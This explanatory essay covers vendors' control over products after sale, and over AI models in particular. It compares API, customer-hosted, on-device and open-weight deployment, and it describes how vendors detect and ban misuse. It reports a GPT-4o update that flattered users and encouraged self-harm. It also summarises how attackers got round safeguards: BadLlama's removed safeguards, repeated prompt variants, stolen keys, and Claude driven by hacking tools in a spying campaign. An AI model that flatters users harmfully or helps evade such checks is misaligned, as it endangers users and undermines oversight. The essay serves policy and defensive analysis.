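# Vendor control over AI systems after they reach the customer

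## What a vendor can still do after a sale

Post-sale control is the power that a vendor, the company that develops or sells a product, keeps over that product after it reaches the customer. A shop that sold a book or a toaster had almost none. Software and permanent network connections gave vendors considerable control, first over video recorders and e-readers, then over cars and household devices. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often have stronger control, because many of their customers never receive the product and only send requests to it. Developers have to decide how much control to keep, and buyers and lawmakers have to decide how much to accept.

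In an early and well-documented case, Kindle owners learned in July 2009 that Amazon had deleted two George Orwell novels they had bought, *1984* and *Animal Farm*, from their devices and refunded the price. Italie (2009), in *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle*, reported Amazon's explanation that a third party without the rights had uploaded the books through its self-service platform, and that Amazon removed the copies from its own systems and customers' devices after the rights holder complained. Amazon's customer service had sent buyers an email implying that the publisher had chosen to pull the titles, but a spokesman said the email was wrong.

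Amazon deleted the Orwell novels from fewer than 2,000 Kindles, according to the AFP report *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009). One of the owners, a Michigan high-school student named Justin Gawronski, had been taking notes for a summer assignment, and his notes referred to passages in a book he no longer had. He and another owner sued, claiming among other things that Amazon had never told Kindle users it could delete their books. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles", and the company settled that autumn.

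The Kindle is a tethered product, meaning one that depends on a continuing connection to its seller for ordinary use. This is roughly the definition that the law professor Aaron Perzanowski gives in Case Western Reserve University's *Living in a 'tethered' economy* (2020). It covers two things that can exist separately: dependence, which means the product fails if the seller's servers go away, and reach, which means the seller can alter the product from a distance. Amazon had complete reach over the Kindle, though owners depended on Amazon only in part because the device can display a downloaded book without a connection.

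Bricking means making a device useless, or much less useful, through software. The word usually refers to a total and permanent loss of function. Tusikov (2019), in *Regulation through "bricking"*, uses it for any impairment that a manufacturer deliberately pushes to a product. This wider sense is more useful here. A remote kill switch is any means of disabling a product from a distance.

### Five powers

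A vendor with a connection to its product can have up to five powers over it.

1. Observe use. Samsung's terms for a smart-television service allow it to monitor customers' "accounts, content, and communications" for breaches of its policies, as Tusikov found.
2. Change the product. Echelon, a maker of exercise machines, issued an update that made its machines need a constant internet connection even for manual workouts, according to the newsletter article *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control*.
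3. Restrict a function or a user. Tesla gave its customers in Florida extra battery capacity as Hurricane Irma approached in 2017, and withdrew it some weeks later from those who had not bought the upgrade.
4. Revoke access. Amazon erased the Kindle of Linn Nygaard, a customer in Norway, citing unspecified abuse of its policies, and restored the dozens of books on it only after critical press coverage around the world.
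5. Retire the product, which means ending its availability on a planned date, usually after notice. Nest, a sister company of Google, ended the service behind its Revolv smart-home hub in May 2016, and the hubs stopped working.

These powers overlap. When Amazon deleted the Orwell novels, it revoked access to two titles by changing what was on the device. The first power also supports the third and fourth, since a vendor that cannot see how people use its product can still retire it for everyone but has little chance of identifying a single customer who misuses it. Tusikov writes that the monitoring that keeps connected devices working also lets the manufacturer detect breaches of its licence.

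### What a vendor can do, may do and must do

Charles Slater, who had paid 99 cents for his copy of *1984*, said in a CBC News report (2009) that he had never imagined Amazon had "the right, the authority or even the ability" to delete it. Slater was right to separate these. A vendor's technical power is what it is able to do, its contractual power comes from what the customer has promised or agreed to, and its legal duty is what it must do whether or not either party wants it.

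In the Orwell case, Amazon plainly had the technical power to delete books that customers had already bought, but its contractual right to do so was doubtful. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Deleting Books a New Kindle Dilemma* (2009) noted that the Kindle's terms of service gave Amazon no such right. The plaintiffs sued for breach of contract, violation of a federal computer-fraud law, and two older wrongs that concern interfering with or taking another person's belongings. The case settled without a court ruling on these claims, and Parekh's *Amazon Settles Kindle Digital Book Deletion for $150K* pointed out that the settlement left the law of digital property as unclear as before.

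In the settlement, reproduced in TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009), Amazon promised that it "will not remotely delete or modify" works on Kindles that customers bought and use in the United States. Amazon may still delete a work if the user consents, if the user asks for a refund or does not pay, if a court or regulator orders it, or if deletion is reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, the device or its network, for example from harmful code. The promise did not require Amazon to remove the deletion function from its software, and it would not have helped Nygaard, who lived in Norway.

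Most contracts between vendors and consumers widen the vendor's power. Perzanowski and Schultz, in *The End of Ownership* (2016), quote later Kindle terms under which content is "licensed, not sold" and Amazon may revoke access without a refund if the customer breaks any term. In principle, an "objectionable" product review would be enough for Amazon to revoke access. Under Nest's licence, as Tusikov describes it, updates install automatically, and customers who do not want them can stop using the product. Few people read such terms, so most customers are legally bound by conditions they do not know about.

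The law can require a vendor to use its control over products it has already sold, even when it would rather not. In 2006 a federal court in Texas found that the satellite-television company EchoStar had infringed patents held by TiVo, a maker of digital video recorders. The judge gave EchoStar thirty days to disable recording and playback in all but 192,708 of the infringing recorders already with customers. There were millions of these recorders, and their owners had done nothing wrong. EchoStar only had to put an update on its central server, and each recorder would have disabled itself the next time it checked in. When Zittrain described the case in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), the order was on hold during an appeal and no recorder had been disabled.

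### Who gains from the connection

TiVo could ask for its court order because EchoStar could carry it out without collecting video recorders from people's homes. Zittrain's central argument is that a government or a successful litigant can make a vendor use whatever control it keeps over a product after the sale. He starts from the personal computer, which anyone could program. That openness encouraged invention but also made the computer easy to infect. He expected fear of malicious code to push people towards appliances that only the vendor could change. Those appliances would be safer and would improve after purchase, but they would also be "contingent", by which he meant that even a customer who had paid in full was in effect renting them. His book, published a year before the Orwell affair, foresaw court-ordered deletions from e-book readers.

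He feared this even where the law is good. A mistaken order would take effect everywhere at once, leaving no stray copies that could be used to correct it. Enforcement would no longer need the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or leak. And a control that a company builds for a country with independent courts works just as well in a country without them.

Zittrain concedes that vendor control has several benefits. He accepts that vendors can fix security holes quickly through the connection, and that complete deletion might be ideal for some material, such as leaked medical records or nuclear weapon designs. Courts may also be more willing to allow something's release if it can be recalled later. Critics thought he exaggerated the danger. A writer at the Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog, replied that tethered and open devices can exist side by side.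 Zittrain answered that programs were already moving from people's own machines to the vendor's servers, so an open computer might end up as little more than a way to use someone else's. His answer has held up well. In a later chapter, *Strategies for a Generative Future* (2008), he treated tethered products as "here to stay" and asked for a right to get one's own data out of them.

Tusikov focuses more on vendors than on governments. She describes the vendor as a private regulator that writes the rules in a licence, interprets them, and enforces them through software, usually without a court. She borrows a distinction between technology that encourages compliance, like a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seatbelt, and technology that forces it, like a cash machine that holds back the money until the customer takes the card. Bricking forces compliance, because the owner cannot disobey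 and then argue about it later.

She does not reject the connection either. Customers install updates unreliably, so automatic security patches do real good, and some buyers may be content to use a product on the manufacturer's conditions. She objects to companies disabling working devices for commercial reasons, such as dropping a product line after a merger. The evidence, which consists of licence texts and a series of American consumer cases, establishes what vendors have reserved the right to do but not how often they do it.

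*The Tethered Economy* (Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski, 2019) acknowledges "the benefits of connection" but argues that, across the market, harm to individual buyers and harm to competition feed each other. Before paying, a buyer has to judge the cost of future service, compatibility with other devices and the difficulty of leaving. After the sale, automated enforcement can replace the legal process in which the buyer might have asserted a right. The paper compares the result to an amusement park, where the seller has no rival to beat because the customers are already inside the gates. One of its proposed remedies would give consumers their own kill switch to cut the connection.

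That remedy works for a door lock or a thermostat, which can still do its basic job on its own. It helps most customers of an AI company much less, because of how AI models work.

### Weights, inference and APIs

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mainly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little until the model gives good outputs. Running the trained model, which means putting in a question or a document and computing a response, is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights, ordinary software and sufficiently powerful computers can do this without any contact with the company that trained the model.

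A vendor's control after a sale depends greatly on who has the weights. In a deployment through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another, the vendor or a cloud company working with it keeps the weights and runs the model. The customer's software sends each request over the network with a key that identifies the account, and gets back only the answer. Zittrain described the same arrangement for Google's maps in 2008. Google gave each web developer a key and reserved the right to revoke it at any time, for any reason, or to end the whole service.

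An AI vendor that works this way can have all five powers without touching the customer's devices. It can log requests, replace the model that answers them, refuse certain subjects, cancel a key, and retire the model. The customer cannot escape this control by cutting the connection without also losing access to the model. The practical protection is therefore a fallback, meaning another model or procedure that takes over when the first one stops.

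By contrast, anyone may download, copy and run an open-weight model, and the vendor has no technical power over the copies unless their users choose to connect to it. The vendor may still have contractual power, because a licence can forbid certain uses, but to enforce the licence it has to find the offender and go to court. It can stop supplying the model (a withdrawal), but it cannot retrieve or disable the copies that people already have (a recall).

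The same goes for most of the safeguards (training, filters, monitoring and account rules) meant to stop harmful use. Monitoring and account rules stay on the vendor's servers. Training travels with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken it by training them further. Customer-hosted deployment lies between these two arrangements, with a closed model running on machines that the customer or its contractor controls. What the vendor can still do there depends on the connection it keeps and on the contract.

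### Stopping harm and keeping the product usable

The best argument for letting vendors keep some control after a sale is that a product may turn out to be dangerous. In 2016 Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones began to overheat, and some exploded. A recall brought back more than 90 per cent of them. Samsung then sent the remaining phones in the United States an update that stopped them from charging. Tusikov, who is critical of bricking (disabling a device through software), considers this a proper use of it. An AI vendor that discovers a customer using its model to prepare a crime can close the account the same day, but it has no such control if the customer is running downloaded weights.

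Owners, including anyone who pays to use an AI system, need to know that the product will keep working on the terms they accepted. The more they build on it, the more an interruption harms them, and the interruption itself can be dangerous. Tusikov points out that a company could get people killed by bricking their smoke alarms or carbon monoxide detectors.

The two aims conflict because both depend on the same mechanism. A vendor cannot build an off switch that works when phones are exploding but fails when a court makes a mistake or new management wants to drop the product line. Removing the switch protects owners from mistaken rulings and changes in management, but it also leaves dangerous products running. The vendor can instead keep the switch and promise to limit its use, as Amazon did in 2009. The fourth exception to that promise allows deletion where it is "reasonably necessary" to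 protect the customer or the network. Amazon makes that judgement first, so an owner who disagrees can object only after the book has been deleted.

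## Choosing how the model is delivered

Amazon's promise not to delete books mattered only because the company could still delete them. An AI developer decides whether to keep similar power over its model when it chooses where the model will run. The main options are access through an API, closed weights on the customer's own machines, a model built into a device, and open weights.

Suppose a hospital's nurses use a language model for triage, sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A nurse types a few lines about a new patient, and the model suggests how soon a doctor should see them. The nurse may see the same screen whichever form of the model the hospital buys, but the form affects the route the request takes and the vendor's opportunities to intervene.

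The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges the options on a scale from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and APIs, to weights that anyone can download. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that such scales leave out too much. They distinguish release (whether a vendor makes a component available) from access (whether people have the money, skill and equipment to use it). They estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least $200,000 of Nvidia processors, not counting servers. Many customers who choose an open model therefore pay another company to run it, and that company gains most of the powers the developer gave up.

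### Through an API

The nurse's text goes to the vendor's server, which checks the hospital's key and may filter the text for forbidden uses. The model then produces an answer, which another filter may check before the server sends it back. The server may also keep a record. The vendor can intervene at every step, even after the model has produced its answer.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, made the safety case for structured access, which he defines as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, meant to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from getting around the limits by modifying or copying the system. The limits can be in the model itself or in the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis can leave medical text in the training data and instead turn away customers who plan to diagnose patients.

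His argument depends on weights being both a tool and information that people can copy and share. An API lets people use the tool in limited ways while the vendor keeps the information. Publishing only part of the information works badly. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce any text. Users couldn't use the model at all unless they found replacement code online, which gave them unrestricted use.

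OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, through an API in 2020. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it did this both to earn income and to be able to respond to misuse, since access to an openly released model "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". It also described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hackers with their own copies would not have needed OpenAI's servers. OpenAI sells API access, so it had a commercial reason to argue this, but the technical point is sound.

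A vendor that can change a model after release can also use that power to correct its own mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

Customers may not want the vendor to be able to change a model so easily. Solaiman and colleagues note that the models behind an API can change without notice. A hospital that has spent months testing one version then has no results for its replacement. The usual protection is version pinning, in which each request names an exact version of the model instead of a general name that leads to whichever version the vendor currently prefers. A vendor can also run separate update channels, so that cautious customers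 get a new version after others have found its faults. Pinning works only as long as the vendor keeps the old version running, and it preserves that version's faults too.

A vendor can give up one form of control and keep the others. The Canadian AI company Cohere offers a hosted service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the goal is to keep prompts and responses unreadable to everyone who helps run the service, including Cohere. Cohere still operates the service and could presumably cut off a customer, but it could not find misuse by reading what customers write.

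Shevlane acknowledges that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing a model spreads less power than people assume. Anyone who downloads the model can use it as they like, but they gain no say in how others use it. He gives the example of an employee, who cannot turn an AI surveillance system on the boss. This is a good answer to someone who wants democratic control of AI, but it does little for the hospital, which doesn't want to control anyone else's use and mainly needs its own model to keep working.

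### On the customer's machines

Some customers cannot send their data to a vendor's server, and most vendors of closed models will not hand over readable weights. Protected hardware can address both constraints. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas inside a processor that shield code and data from the rest of the computer, even while the processor is using them. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a proof that particular software is running in such an area.

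NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* sets out the steps. The vendor ships a sealed software package and encrypted weights, and the hospital starts the package on approved hardware. The hardware sends its attestation to a key-release service. If the attestation meets the release policy, the service sends the decryption key into the protected area, where the weights are decrypted. The nurse's request travels over the hospital's own network into that area, and the answer returns the same way. The hospital's technicians can start and stop the server but cannot read the weights.

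A vendor that works this way can build filters into the package, but it no longer sees or blocks individual requests. Its main chance to intervene is when the server requests the key. The protection slows the model only slightly in a data centre. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion.

How much control the vendor keeps depends on how often the server must contact it. Google Cloud sells a version of its Gemini models that runs on a Google-certified server on the customer's premises. The customer owns and maintains the machine, while Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The server must exchange a constant "heartbeat" with Google to renew its attestation. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive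 minutes, the protected part of the server shuts down until contact resumes. With this server, the hospital would keep its patient notes on site, but its triage model would stop working if the connection were lost for more than half an hour.

Microsoft shares control with customers differently in its containers, which are packaged AI services for tasks such as transcribing speech and reading documents. Customers run the containers on their own machines and choose when to install a new version. The containers need a valid key, and the licence requires them to stay connected to Microsoft's metering service while running. They report how much the customer has used but don't send Microsoft the customer's data.

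Both companies also sell versions that need no connection. Microsoft reviews each application for its offline containers, accepts only customers it considers strategic, and charges for a year in advance. A licence file is the key that decrypts parts of the software. Google Cloud describes its air-gapped system, meaning one with no link to outside networks, as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity".

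Even an isolated machine can disable itself. In April 2026 Cirrascale, a cloud company, announced that it would supply Gemini on customers' premises, either connected or fully offline. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, says in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model is held only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone tampers with the protection, the machine shuts down, marks itself as tampered with, and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. If a server may never connect, Cirrascale updates the model by erasing that server and delivering another with the new version. The vendor therefore sets the shutdown triggers in advance, but cannot shut down an offline server remotely.

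Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, still presents a choice between a connected system that Google manages and a fully isolated one. Gillin (2026), in *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads*, describes a newer arrangement in which model developers and customers each control their own encryption keys. Vast Data, a data-infrastructure company, launched the product in September 2026, with Cohere among the first partners. It works in customers' data centres, in AI clouds and on isolated networks. The developer's base weights can be used with weights that the customer has trained further, without either side revealing its own to the other. A buyer should ask whether the server must contact the developer's key service each time it restarts, because the developer could then end the customer's access by refusing the request. One issue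 in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was whether the company had kept any such means of cutting off access to Claude Gov, its models for US national security customers.

### Inside a device

An ambulance crew might carry a tablet that runs a small triage model on its own chip, so the crew's text and the model's answers never leave the tablet. The vendor has no part in these requests. It can set limits before it ships the model and change them when the tablet next connects for an update. Shevlane calls control over software on the user's own hardware "an uphill struggle", but he accepts that some products need to run software locally, such as self-driving cars, which cannot count on having a signal.

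Manufacturers increasingly license models for each device or each use, according to *Tessera* (2026). Devices protect weights less well than data centres do, because the owner has physical access to the hardware and the chips often share memory with the rest of the system. *Tessera* recovered the complete weights of three small models from an Nvidia board designed for such devices, without exploiting any software flaw. *Amulet* (2025) describes a defence that scrambles the weights so that an ordinary fast chip can use them without revealing them. It performs better than earlier methods, but answers can still take up to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected chip.

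*CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that OpenVINO and Windows ML, two widely used systems for running models, already accept encrypted models, though only in certain file formats. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to a single device's hardware, so that a copy would not work on another device. This would not by itself let the vendor switch off the original. To do that, the vendor needs a connection to the device or, as Shevlane suggests, a licence key with an expiry date.

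The designers also have to decide whether a model should keep running when its device cannot reach the vendor. If it does, a revoked model will keep working on every device that stays offline. If it stops, an ambulance in a valley without a signal loses its triage tool. A grace period of a few days is a reasonable compromise, though it allows a dangerous model to keep running offline for up to that long after the vendor revokes it.

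### Open weights

The hospital's technicians download the weights once and load them onto a server. When a nurse sends a request, that server processes it and returns the response. The developer takes no part in this and usually does not know that the hospital is using the model. The hospital can turn off any filter on the server.

Weights are an ordinary file, and every copy works as well as the original. A developer that wanted to recall them would have to find everyone with a copy and persuade each of them to delete it. Samsung could disable its overheating phones because each was a separate object that still accepted Samsung's updates. A model file accepts no updates, and adding a licence check would not help, since anyone can run the weights with different software. Encrypting the weights would prevent this, but they would then no longer be open.

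Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o, which OpenAI fixed by reversing an update, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering gpt-oss-120b but could not recall the copies already downloaded. Other developers also modify open models and publish the results, often in other countries, so even a complete list of the original downloads would miss the modified versions.

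The developer therefore has to make its safety decisions before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws this conclusion, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers should set stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones, which can rely on built-in safeguards and restricted access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach that delays release when a model fails concrete safety tests. Developers can also start with partial access and publish the weights later, which keeps their options open because they can't undo publication. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, when it released the smaller versions first and the full model after seeing no significant misuse.

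For an owner, the main attraction can be that the vendor cannot take the model back. Solaiman and colleagues note that local hosting guarantees the same version of the model with no outside dependency, so no vendor can force the owner off that version. Local hosting also lets the owner adapt the model freely. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets US government agencies run Nvidia's open Nemotron models on isolated networks, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights.

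### What open-weight licences claim

Developers of open-weight models often claim by contract some of the powers they have given up in practice. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) examines Meta's licence for Llama 3.2. A company with more than 700 million monthly users needs Meta's permission to use the model, and the licence forbids all users from using it for certain listed purposes. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it.

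In its terms for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, Google reserves the right to restrict, remotely or otherwise, any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. Google could do this on a service it hosts, but the Gemma files contain no mechanism for restricting a copy on someone else's server. OpenRAIL licences, which became well known in 2022 through the image generator Stable Diffusion, contain a similar clause and require anyone who passes the model on to pass on the restrictions too. By contrast, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of banned uses.

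All these terms are hard to enforce. "BadLlama", a version of Llama with its safeguards removed, "plausibly violates" Meta's licence according to Nobel and colleagues, but the licence did not prevent its creation. Solaiman and colleagues add that the more developers customise their licences, the harder those licences can be to enforce. It is also unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since a training program, not a human author, sets the numbers. If it does not, the licence binds people only as a contract, and someone who got the file from a friend may never have agreed to it.

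These licences have the most effect on customers who want to obey them. A hospital that received a termination notice from Meta would probably comply, because it has lawyers, insurers and a reputation to protect. An anonymous fraudster would ignore the notice. Licences are therefore weak protection against serious misuse, since the people who would commit it are the least likely to comply.

### The five powers under each form

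In the table, "technical" means the vendor can act without the customer's cooperation, and "contractual" means it can only demand that the customer act. "Absent" means it normally has neither power. The entries describe typical arrangements, and a contract can add to them.

| Power | API | Customer-hosted closed weights | Inside a device | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe use | Technical | Technical for usage totals if connected; contractual if offline | Technical if the device reports back; otherwise absent | Absent |
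| Change the model | Technical | Technical if the vendor manages the software; otherwise contractual | Technical at the next update; absent if the device stays offline | Absent |
| Restrict a function or user | Technical | Technical if the vendor manages the software; otherwise contractual | Technical at the next update; otherwise contractual | Contractual, if the licence restricts use |
| Revoke access | Technical | Technical if a key or licence check needs a connection; otherwise contractual | Technical if the device checks a licence; otherwise contractual | Contractual, if the licence allows termination |
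| Retire the model | Technical | Technical if connected; contractual if offline | Technical if the device needs a server; otherwise absent | Absent |

The column for customer-hosted weights has the most conditions, and a buyer cannot tell from the product's label whether they are met. Google's connected server and Microsoft's offline containers both count as AI on the customer's own premises, but Google can change the software on its server, while Microsoft has no access to its containers. A buyer has to ask what the system contacts, how often, and what happens when it gets no reply.

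### A flaw found on Tuesday

The vendor discovers that its triage model rates some heart attacks as minor when the patient has diabetes. An earlier version does not have this flaw.

If the hospital uses an API, the vendor can restore the earlier version for every customer that evening, or make the service reject any case that involves diabetes. If the vendor keeps logs and the contract allows it to search them, it can also list the affected requests so the hospital can call those patients back. If the hospital has pinned a version, the vendor must either override the pin, which gives the nurses a model that the hospital may never have tested, or leave the flaw in place until the hospital agrees to a change. The vendor could switch the model off within minutes, but that is safe only if the nurses have a fallback, such as a paper triage chart.

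If the model has closed weights and runs on a connected server in the hospital, what the vendor can do depends on who controls the updates. A vendor that manages the software, as Google does, could probably install the earlier version overnight. It could also stop the model. Google presents its heartbeat as a security check, but if the vendor stopped answering it, the protected machines would shut down after half an hour. Under an arrangement like Microsoft's, the vendor would either warn the hospital and wait for it to update, or cancel the hospital's key. The vendor couldn't identify the affected patients in either case, because their notes never left the building.

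If the hospital's server is offline, someone has to telephone the hospital to have the model stopped. A licence that expires in December would not stop it soon enough. The hospital can stop the model on Tuesday night if the right person answers, but a replacement server may not arrive by Wednesday.

The vendor can publish an update for the ambulance tablets on Tuesday evening. Tablets in vehicles that return to a connected station will have it by morning, but any that stay out of range will still have the flawed model on Wednesday. If another company makes the tablets, it probably runs the update channel too, so the vendor would first have to persuade it to release the update.

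If a vendor finds a flaw in a model it released with open weights, it can publish a warning, replace the file on its own page and ask hosting sites to remove the old one. It cannot contact a hospital that it doesn't know is using the model. If a supplier has retrained the model and sold it under another name, nobody at the hospital will connect the warning with the software on the ward. If the warning does get through, the hospital's technicians can test for the flaw on past cases and load the earlier version the same night, without waiting for anyone. If it doesn't, the nurses will keep using the flawed model, and the vendor will have no way of finding out.

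## Deciding which controls are needed against misuse

Misuse is the use of a model for harm that the vendor's rules forbid. Customers who misuse a model hide from the vendor, unlike the triage model's customers, who wanted to hear from the vendor about the flaw. A vendor that hosts its own model can look for customers who misuse it and cut them off, while the developer of an open-weight model can rely only on protections it built in before release. How much either control helps also depends on what people do after a refusal, since some will use another model.

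### From a log to a ban

A vendor that hosts its AI system can log use, detect and investigate misuse, block it or ban the account, patch the system, and share what it learned. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes much the same sequence, with a separate step for identifying who is behind an account.

Logging means storing each request and its answer with the account that sent the request. A vendor can filter requests without storing them, but then it can't review earlier requests when a later one looks suspicious.

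Detection relies heavily on classifiers, programs that score text for signs of a forbidden use, but outside tips also matter. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian fraud network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, which the company found thanks to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner.

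Investigating misuse requires people who are allowed to read the logged text, because a single request seldom shows whether a user is doing something wrong. The user of one banned account had used Claude to find goods for Russian government and defence customers despite European trade controls. The user asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, as any honest purchasing clerk might.

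A vendor can block a single request within seconds using only a classifier, but banning an account takes longer because it requires evidence about the customer. Some requests are too ambiguous for either, since network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), for its most capable models Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited work, such as writing ransomware, and sends ambiguous requests through a programme that verifies security professionals.

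Patching uses a case of misuse to improve the vendor's detection, and sharing the case helps other companies improve theirs. Sharing can matter as much as patching because misusers often combine services. A Chinese app studio used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps, another company's model to suggest replies to its human staff, and a third model to make the pictures. Anthropic could stop only the part that ran on Claude, so it passed its findings to the other AI developers and to Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps.

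Every step can also affect the wrong person. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the preceding six months. These totals cover every breach of its terms, including use from countries it does not serve, so they are not counts of dangerous users. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of the appeals, compared with about 3 per cent in the previous half-year. The true rate of wrongful bans could be well above or below these percentages, because nobody appeals a ban on a throwaway account and some people with a good case never appeal.

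### Thirty days of records

Until June 2026, some business customers could use any of Anthropic's generally available models under zero data retention, meaning the vendor does not store their prompts or the answers. Anthropic ended this for Fable 5 and for Mythos 5, which is open only to approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards. From 9 June, *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required Anthropic to keep prompts and answers from both for 30 days, even when customers used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

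Anthropic's reason for storing the text was that some attacks show up only across many requests. A person may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and a spy may divide an operation into tasks that look harmless one by one. By default no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The text is deleted after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it.

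In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform had sent its traffic through a zero-retention service, which hid the content. The classifier had worked as intended on each request, but finding the platform required someone to connect the requests.

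CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that many companies, especially in regulated industries, objected to a vendor holding their confidential text, and that Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in less than three months. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a replacement in which customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and for stolen passwords or keys, and send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate.

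Warning the customer suits a bank whose key has been stolen, since the bank wants to catch the thief. It is a weaker check when the customer is the one misusing the system, because the warning goes to the misuser. Anthropic can reduce that risk by choosing which customers are eligible. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default in November 2026, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers' own internal applications. Real-time classifiers and account enforcement apply in either case, and Anthropic may withdraw the option if someone misuses it.

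### What happened before the bans

OpenAI (2025) had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. It judged that these networks mostly used AI to speed up old methods and gained no new means of attack from its models. Guru and colleagues studied only hacking, using 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk out of 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or likely damage. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

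The top score went to a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had connected Claude to standard hacking tools so that it carried out most stages by itself, and they broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. They used an ordinary number of techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts had used, so a detector that only counted suspicious techniques would have ranked the campaign with dozens of less serious ones.

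Anthropic's September 2026 report covers the period from December 2025 to August 2026. The table gives five of its cases.

| Case | Known length of activity | What happened before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group | About three weeks on one stolen key | They compromised a French retail chain and probed an identity platform |
| A lone French-speaking political hacker | A month, on stolen keys | The hacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets; one theft took about 140,000 records, some showing political opinions |
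| The dating-app studio | At least two weeks | More than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people |
| A researcher adapting bird flu to mammals | Several weeks | Claude helped with planning and data analysis over thousands of messages |
| Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude's abilities | May to July 2026 | Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges |

These lengths show how long the activity went on, not how long Anthropic took to notice it or how long it then watched before acting, but they can still be compared with the speed of an attack. One of the data thieves went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban three weeks later protects the next victim at best, so a vendor worried about hacking needs blocks that work on each request. In the bird-flu case, classifiers of this kind on the stronger models kept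 the researcher on Anthropic's weakest ones, where the help was mostly clerical.

Stolen keys make bans even harder, because the traffic appears to come from the key's rightful owner, and simply closing the owner's account would cut off the victim.

Vendors have more time to stop slower schemes. Anthropic removed the account that a French advertising agency used to write for about 70 fake news sites. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles but had not yet built a real audience. The ban may only partly explain this, because most propaganda of this kind fails anyway. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), AI-written posts from the same batch drew between almost no views and tens of thousands, and the popularity of the posting account seemed to matter more than the text.

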